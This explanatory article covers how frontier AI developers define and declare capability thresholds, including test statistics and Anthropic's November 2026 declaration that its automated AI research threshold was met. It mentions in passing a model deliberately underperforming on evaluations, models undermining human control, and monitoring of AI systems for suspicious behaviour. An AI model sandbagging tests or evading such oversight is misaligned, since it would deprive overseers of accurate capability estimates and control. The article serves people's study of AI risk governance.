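# Declaring an AI Capability Threshold Crossed When Evaluations Disagree or Confidence Falls

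## What does it mean to declare that an AI capability threshold has been crossed?

A capability threshold is a written description of something an AI model might be able to do. A typical example is "The model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon." The company developing the model has said it will add safeguards or take other steps if the model reaches the threshold. Developers would rather not apply strong safeguards to every model, because they cost money, take time, and get in the way of legitimate users. Declaring the threshold crossed means stating publicly that the model now has the ability described.

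METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy based on it that September. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies, and nine of them used capability thresholds. Legislators have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now keeps a separate document for these legal duties but describes its older voluntary framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

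### Threshold, cut-off and determination

People use the word "threshold" for three different things, and much confusion follows from it.

In the biology example, the threshold as written is crossed when a novice with the model gets further towards a weapon than a novice without it. Nobody can run that test for real, so the developer picks a stand-in, such as a 100-question quiz on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and sets a cut-off beforehand of 80 right answers. A new model that scores 84 has passed the cut-off but may not have reached the threshold, because answering questions about a procedure is different from getting a beginner through it at the bench. Somebody has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, using the score and whatever else the company knows about the model. That decision is the determination, and the declaration is its public statement.

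Each of these can change without the others changing. The developer can switch to a harder quiz without changing the threshold, or reword the threshold and keep the same quiz. Two committees can look at the same score of 84 and, both in good faith, reach opposite determinations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the parts of a declaration unusually clearly. It uses "indicative thresholds", which are levels of performance, fixed in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group weighs the scores using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory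 study or an outside assessment. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decision. That committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted in November, uses looser wording, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

Anthropic has loosened the link between its tests and its determinations. Its 2023 policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped them because, it said, predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative" and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, goes further, stating that the company cannot give highly specific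 detail in advance on which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been crossed. This lets Anthropic use the best test available at the time, but outsiders can no longer check its determination against a cutoff chosen before the results were known. Anthropic partly concedes this when it writes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

### How three developers word their thresholds

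OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. In biology, High means that the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with a basic technical background, enough to let them create a known threat. Critical means that the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. If OpenAI determines that a model has High capability, it must have safeguards in place before release and tighten security for the model. If it determines that a model has Critical capability, its rule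 is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

When OpenAI published that text in April 2025, it expected to make another update before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, even though models were already approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

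Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a table. One biology row covers models that significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could substitute for the experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, from a few hundred world-leading specialists, to develop a novel weapon. Other rows cover sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily, and the automation of research, including AI research. The table lists two sets of measures for each threshold. The first is Anthropic's own plan, which for the first biology threshold is to maintain at least its current "ASL-3" protections. These include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security measures. The second set is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole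 industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic must also discuss, in a risk report every three to six months, whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, is the fourth edition since May 2024, according to the company's *Frontier safety* page. The biology level falls under a wider heading of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and describes a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift (improvement over what they could do without it) to add expected harm at severe scale. The company has now added "tracked" levels below the critical ones for harm that would be significant but not severe, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses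 the two separately. Each critical level also has an alert threshold ahead of it, an early flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind must assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, which may consist of moving the alert threshold if the model turns out to be far off. When a model reaches the critical level itself, the company can release it to outside users only after a governance body has accepted the remaining risk, based on a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

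The novice example fits all three companies' thresholds, but they word them differently. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI and also requires expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic names no comparison year in its novice row. None of the three puts a number on "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe scale" in the threshold itself. The same model with the same test results could therefore cross the threshold at one company but not at another, without either company having made a mistake.

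### What a test can settle

Rule-in is evidence strong enough to conclude that a model has reached a threshold, and rule-out is evidence strong enough to conclude that it is below. Most tests, even good ones, can support only one of these conclusions.

For example, suppose 200 models take the quiz, and only 100 of them can give a novice meaningful help (the figures are invented). Of the models that can help, 98 score 80 or more, since a model that can coach someone through the work will nearly always know the answers. Of those that can't, 60 also score 80 or more, because they have learned the textbook material without being able to coach anyone.

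- 42 models score below 80, and only 2 of them have the ability, or about 5%. A low score comes close to ruling the ability out.
- 158 models score 80 or more, and 98 of them have the ability, or 62%. Before the quiz the figure was 50%, so a high score has taught the developer little.

By contrast, a trial with real novices tends to be better at confirming that a model has the ability than at ruling it out. Half the novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and half without. Such trials are small and novices vary a great deal, so suppose that a clear benefit shows up for only 50 of the 100 able models and, by luck, for 2 of the 100 others. A clear benefit then means a 96% chance that the model has the ability (50 of 52). Without one, the chance is still 34% (50 of 148), which is too high to rule the ability out.

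Another weakness of the quiz is that a low score can rule out a capability only if the testers got the model to show its full ability. If the model refused half the questions, had poor prompts and no tools, or deliberately underperformed, a low score means very little. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI does a good deal of it, testing versions of its models that hardly ever refuse and giving them the best supporting software it has. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Taken strictly, that means no score rules out a capability by itself. The developer also needs an argument that better elicitation would not close the gap between the score and the cut-off.

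Once every new model scores above 80 on a quiz, the quiz can no longer rule out the capability in any of them, and a high score was never strong evidence that a model has it.

A determination can be wrong in two ways. A missed crossing is a determination that the model has not reached the threshold when it has, and a false alarm is a determination that it has when it has not. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which means few errors of either kind. Recall is the share of real crossings that the test detects, and it would be 98% if the developer followed the quiz alone. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it would be only 62%. Raising the cut-off to 90 would reduce false alarms but miss more crossings, and lowering it to 70 would do the reverse. No cut-off would eliminate both kinds of error without a better test.

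Missed crossings and false alarms harm different people. If a developer misses a crossing, the public is exposed to a model that can help novices towards a weapon and lacks matching safeguards. If it raises a false alarm, it pays for safeguards it did not need, and those safeguards block ordinary questions from working biologists. The company making the determination feels the consequences of a false alarm sooner and more surely than those of a missed crossing.

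The score also depends on luck in which questions were asked. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true scores reasonably compatible with the measured one. If the 100 questions are treated as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the model's score of 84% has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or about 3.7 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about 77% to 91%. The "95%" describes the method. If the testers repeatedly drew fresh sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score the model would get on the whole pool. This interval includes the cut-off of 80%, so the quiz has not established whether the model is above or below it. With 400 questions and the same 84% score, the interval would narrow to between 80.4% and 87.6%, which is entirely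 above the cut-off.

Adding questions reduces only this kind of uncertainty. The interval would be the same if the quiz tested the wrong skills or the model had held back.

### Five things a developer can say

With a score in hand and these limits in mind, a developer has five statements open to it.

| Statement | What it claims about the novice threshold | What it commits the developer to |
|---|---|---|
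| Reached | The model can give a novice meaningful help | The safeguards attached to that threshold |
| Not reached | The model cannot | No new safeguards, but the developer vouches for its tests and its elicitation |
| Cannot be ruled out | Nothing either way; the evidence does not exclude the ability | Often nothing automatic; more testing and preparation of safeguards would be the natural response |
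| Treated as reached by precaution | Nothing either way | The same safeguards as "reached", until better evidence arrives |
| No judgement | Nothing; the evidence does not support a verdict | An explanation and further work, with the question of safeguards still open |

OpenAI used two of these about a single model, Astra, within a month. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which was a statement about the state of the evidence. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* declared that the model itself met the Critical threshold, and attributed the change to further evidence and additional evaluations.

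It is not entirely clear what a company must do when it finds that a threshold "cannot be ruled out". The phrase is not among the three outcomes that OpenAI lists for its advisory group, although that list is open-ended. In the same framework, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and requires extra protection for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. Whether failing to rule out a threshold counts as a forecast is open to interpretation. Google DeepMind removes this doubt for one threshold by including the phrase in its definition. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further measures, the model would significantly undermine human control. The wording is also spreading, and the commentator thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its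 summary of that model's safety assessment, could not rule out various thresholds.

A precautionary designation goes a step further, because the developer applies the safeguards without deciding whether the model has the ability. Day to day, this may look the same as a finding of "reached". But if a better test later rules the ability out, the developer can lift a precautionary designation without having been wrong, whereas it would have to retract a finding of "reached". Anyone counting the models that have crossed a threshold also needs to keep the two separate, because a precautionary designation is not a finding that the model has the ability.

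An outside evaluator can withhold judgement more easily than a developer can. The evaluator can publish its reasons and stop there. A developer with a finished model has to either release it or hold it back, and if it releases the model without the extra safeguards, it is doing the same thing it would have done had it found that the threshold wasn't reached.

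## How did Anthropic come to declare its AI research threshold met in November 2026?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors, in one paragraph of a document for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that document with the earlier versions. Anthropic had reported three months earlier that it had not met the threshold, and the day before the announcement it had published a judgement that its newest model did not meet it. During those three months Anthropic and METR had produced several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and most fell a little short of the doubling required by the policy.

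### The threshold in the July 2026 policy

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that could take over or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, elite research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The company gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now it assesses only AI research. Current systems are probably strongest in that field, and their effect there is easier to assess than in the others. A large enough speed-up in AI research could also very quickly bring about every other danger the policy covers.

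Anthropic names two routes by which it will consider the threshold met. The replacement route asks whether its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The acceleration route concerns the pace of progress and has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI capabilities taken together.
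- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Only the doubling is quantified. The condition about causes requires only plausibility, which is a much lower standard than proof. Because of the word "expect," the company can meet the threshold before any doubling has shown up in its models, which is what it said had happened in November.

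Doubling here means achieving in one year the progress that would take two years at the baseline rate. Because progress in AI compounds, the gains from those two years multiply rather than add. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company progressing at double that rate would achieve a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. The policy also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress.

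Progress has to be double each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to its research. Nobody can observe that rate, because it is what this year's staff and chips would achieve with no help from AI. The second is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the condition is met. Suppose an index of capabilities rises 20 points this year, and the best three-generation stretch before AI began to help averaged 9 points a year. The ratio is 2.2, more than double. But Anthropic has since hired people and bought chips, so suppose it would have expected 12 points this year even without AI. The higher baseline applies, so the ratio is only 1.7 and the company has not met the condition.

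### August to October: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic applied this test in its August risk report and concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators, which should change before the scores of finished models do, showed a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the faster progress of 2025, but it believed that its models had since become "a key factor in the faster trends".

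METR later read a private version of the same report, which was worded less firmly. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just under a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

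The public phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate for a factor of 1.97, but it was unhelpful because readers could as easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

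Anthropic published further figures in the autumn in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

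The rise from these figures to METR's later 1.9, between September and November, was mainly a change in the estimate and doesn't show that research was getting faster by the month. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97 are all consistent with it. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because recent internal models were added to the calculation. Anthropic and METR were measuring the same period, with more data points at the end of it.

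### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

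The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one scale. A model's score depends on how well it does on each benchmark and how hard that benchmark is, so scores can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rise was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, which means Anthropic made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

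The interval runs from well below the policy's threshold of a twofold acceleration to well above it, and the probability that the true figure exceeds two is a separate question. The central estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The alternative estimate hardest to reconcile with 1.9 includes models from all developers and gives 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 partly reflects that tuning and 1.9 is the better measure of Anthropic's progress.

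The result also depends on models that nobody outside the company could test. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended in July, in August to September and in September to October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. That account is very hard to sustain given the unreleased models, which are the strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration but also the evidence outsiders are least able to check.

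METR's staff went beyond the index figure and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the statistical interval. The interval accounts for scatter in the scores around the two trend lines, but not for the possibility that the index misses something important about research ability, or that good scores on clearly specified tasks are weak evidence of ability on messier work.

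#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The judgement rested partly on ruling out another explanation, as the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first months of the speed-up, in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

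The AI systems mostly acted as assistants to human researchers, who still directed the work. METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", and it found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent progress from accelerating further. This last finding is directly relevant to the policy's test of whether the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration.

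The assessment also includes a much larger figure, from informal Slack polls and interviews. On average, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

This is weak evidence about the pace of progress. People are bad at estimating how they would have fared without a tool they use all day, and those who answer an informal poll may well be the enthusiasts. In May, METR (2026) had objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, saying the survey did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Even if the figure of 12 were right, it would not mean that progress was 12 times faster. Suppose a research result takes ten weeks, six of them spent waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips.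 If AI makes the other four weeks of work 12 times faster, that work shrinks to about two working days, but the result still takes a little over six weeks, so the whole project is only about 1.6 times faster. A laboratory can therefore have a 12-fold productivity gain while its rate of progress only doubles.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".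 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Zinner, the evidence it could not discuss included forecasts of future models' performance.

METR's staff acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders cannot weigh that evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal for such an important question.

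Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the decision the same day in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was making the company's research faster, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worried about.

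This argument is reasonable for hiding methods but weaker for hiding quantities. A description of a new training technique could help a competitor. It is less obvious how a forecast of the next model's index score would help, except by confirming that faster progress is possible, which METR's report had already done. Some forecasts may reveal more, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell which kind Anthropic removed.

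### Whether the threshold had already been crossed

Alongside the main assessment, METR published a shorter document on the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but disagrees about the threshold and thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed it.

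The two views are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an "early warning". Crossing it means that danger may be coming and preparations should begin, not that the models in use are already dangerous.

"Plausible" did not mean "probable" either. Zinner reports from the review that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. They disagreed with the August report over how much doubt it should have conveyed.

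Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, compared their report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Her claim does not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July, because she was assessing the situation in the autumn, with three more months of data.

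The policy's text gives her considerable support. It requires double the historical rate, and METR's overall judgement was a rate of about twice the historical one. AI need only plausibly account for a substantial share of the acceleration, and METR attributed perhaps 80% to it. Another criterion is whether continuation would probably bring more acceleration, and METR found no significant bottleneck ahead. Even if the central figure is slightly below 2, the policy includes the words "or expect", and a company at 1.9 and speeding up has good reason to expect to reach 2.

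The case against her depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared the present with what Anthropic achieved between March 2024 and October 2025. The policy also requires a comparison with what Anthropic would have achieved this year without AI, and METR's own figures suggest that this would have been somewhat more. If the old rate is 1, the present rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, other factors supplied 0.18, and without AI the company would now be progressing at 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an acceleration of only about 1.6. By the same method, the measured figure would have to reach about 2.7, close to the top of METR's interval, before progress was double what it would have been without AI.

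That calculation is rough, since it assumes that the two contributions add up and relies on a percentage that METR called a guess. The policy's structure also counts against it, because Anthropic lists growth in staff and computing power under a separate condition about causes, which requires only that AI be a substantial part of the explanation. If the baseline already excluded those factors, that condition would be almost redundant. On this reading, the policy calls for a comparison with the historical rate, and Cotra's conclusion follows fairly easily. Both readings fit the policy's wording, and the difference between them is larger than the gap between 1.9 and 2.

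In his statement, McCandlish promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood against the policy. Five days later, the company said elsewhere where it stood against the policy, but did not include the analysis.

### Three filings and a system card

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must describe the business and warn investors of the risks, and the company can amend it until the sale. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates Anthropic's first public version to 26 October and an amended one to 2 November. A second amendment followed on 10 November, one day after the date on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner compared the passages, which show the company's position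 shifting as follows.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First public filing | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it has in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
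| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress |

In October Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration too late. A week later, in the 2 November version, it wrote that this had already happened once. Much of the evidence on the speed of research "is derived from lagging indicators", as the company put it in the filing. By the time a new model's scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind that model is months old. Anthropic had already noticed one acceleration too late, so it had good reason to stop waiting for the scores, which helps explain the declaration.

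In the second amendment, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. The deletion does not appear to mean that one of them now did, because Anthropic wrote in the same paragraph that it based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's general pace of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

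Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also redacted the forecasts from METR's assessment, so the public could not examine the expectations on which the determination was based.

The reasons the wording changed twice in fifteen days are not public. METR's staff finished their work on 29 October, four days before "may imminently meet" appeared, and published it on 5 November, five days before "met" appeared. METR's work may have influenced the changes, but the timing also fits other explanations. The National Law Review, writing about the financial sections, notes that changes between versions can come from the regulator's comments, new developments in the business or management's choices about disclosure.

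It is also unclear which way the company's interests pointed. The paragraph is a warning in a list of risks, and investors can sue a company that leaves out a material risk. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop" (using AI to improve AI), with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. An investor who accepted that plan could take news of the threshold as a sign that the plan was working.

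#### Why the card and the filing can both be right

Anthropic gave opposite verdicts on the same threshold, a day apart, in the system card and the second amendment because the two documents assess different things. The card covers a single model. Anthropic wrote there that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to standing in for its research staff, which rules out the replacement route for that model, and that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold overall. The amendment covers the company's rate of progress, including progress it had not yet made, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met even though it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met it.

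The policy allows for this because its acceleration route concerns a trend across several generations of models and accepts an expected doubling of the pace as well as an observed one. Under that route, it is odd to ask whether any one model has crossed the threshold, since a single model can at most contribute to the doubling.

Still, the policy is inconsistent about whether the company or a model meets the threshold. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold, and several duties depend on that label. One is a full outside review of any risk report that covers highly capable models and hides information an outside researcher would need. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, a future report could cover no highly capable models, and the duty would never apply. Anthropic could avoid this by treating the company-wide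 determination as enough. Its separate plan for the threshold suggests this approach, since it calls for risk reports "subject to external review".

### After the declaration

The determination does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan for this threshold is a set of projects:

- research into unconventional ways of protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers in the world;
- a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical AI development activity and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI;
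- systematic checks of its models' tendencies, including study of their internal workings and attempts to fool its own auditing methods;
- internal testing of its safeguards that finds more ways around them than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programme together.

The logging project addresses a risk that Anthropic described to investors. As the company hands more of its research to Claude, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could then become hard for any person or group to understand and control. The policy's industry-wide recommendations, which do not bind Anthropic, go much further. They include security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model, and a strong argument that not even the company's chief executive could misuse one to cause a catastrophe.

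Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it has developed or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A determination about future models seems to bring Anthropic close to meeting the first condition, but the second will be much harder to meet, because any company would find it difficult to get clear evidence that no rival is near. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its own AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. While Anthropic lacks clear evidence that its competitors are behind, it can declare the threshold met and continue developing and deploying models.

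Anthropic committed to little in the filing. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, was still assessing the underlying data and would publish further reports. It had also promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. When Zinner looked on 12 November, he found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, and the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report. Readers who followed Anthropic's safety pages but not its securities filings had no way of knowing about the determination.

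The policy's deadlines allow that silence for a while. The next regular risk report is due between November and February. A faster rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start with a finding about an existing model, but the November determination was expressly about future models.

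METR meanwhile returned to the question. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from their tests of publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. The second half of the title says these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

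## Why do evaluations disagree, and how should their results be combined?

Anthropic's November documents contain opposite verdicts because one is about a model and the other is about a company. Tests of a single model often conflict too, and a developer has to work out why before deciding how to respond. Both results may be right if the tests measure different abilities, but if the model had poor tools in one test, the developer should discount its low score on that test.

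### Where the disagreement comes from

Written biology tests and laboratory work give quite different impressions of how much AI can help a beginner. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare the scores of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of human experts on six tests. The model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three, although it took an easier version of one test.

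That same summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps novices do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use ordinary websites, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without teachers or protocols on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Success meant finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

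Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter of what they were without it or multiplied them by about two and a half. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. They put a 95% probability on a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability on any benefit at all. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

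The trial therefore doesn't contradict the written tests. A model can answer a test question correctly while a novice fails to get the same answer out of it, or gets the answer and then lets the cells die. For the DNA assembly task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

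#### Different set-ups

A model's score on a task can vary greatly with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a best speed-up of 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The choice of scaffold therefore determined whether the model fell just short of a day's expert work or exceeded a week's.

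The 190-fold result gives a fairer comparison between Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because Anthropic tested them all on the same standard scaffold. The 427-fold result is more relevant to a threshold decision, which depends on what the model can do for someone who equips it well.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For comparison, a model that solves a task on 15% of tries will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The 80% figure is the better one if the user can recognise the successful attempt, as a programmer with good automatic checks can. A novice with ten different laboratory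 protocols probably can't, so 15% is the better figure in that case.

#### Tests that have become too easy

OpenAI gave o1 and its later model o3 a virology test with one right option per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder format that requires picking every right option and no wrong ones. On that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation, the point at which a test no longer measures differences between models. If so, the equal scores on it are not evidence that o3 failed to improve on o1.

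#### What people report and what researchers measure

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned experienced open-source programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the programmers thought AI was speeding them up.

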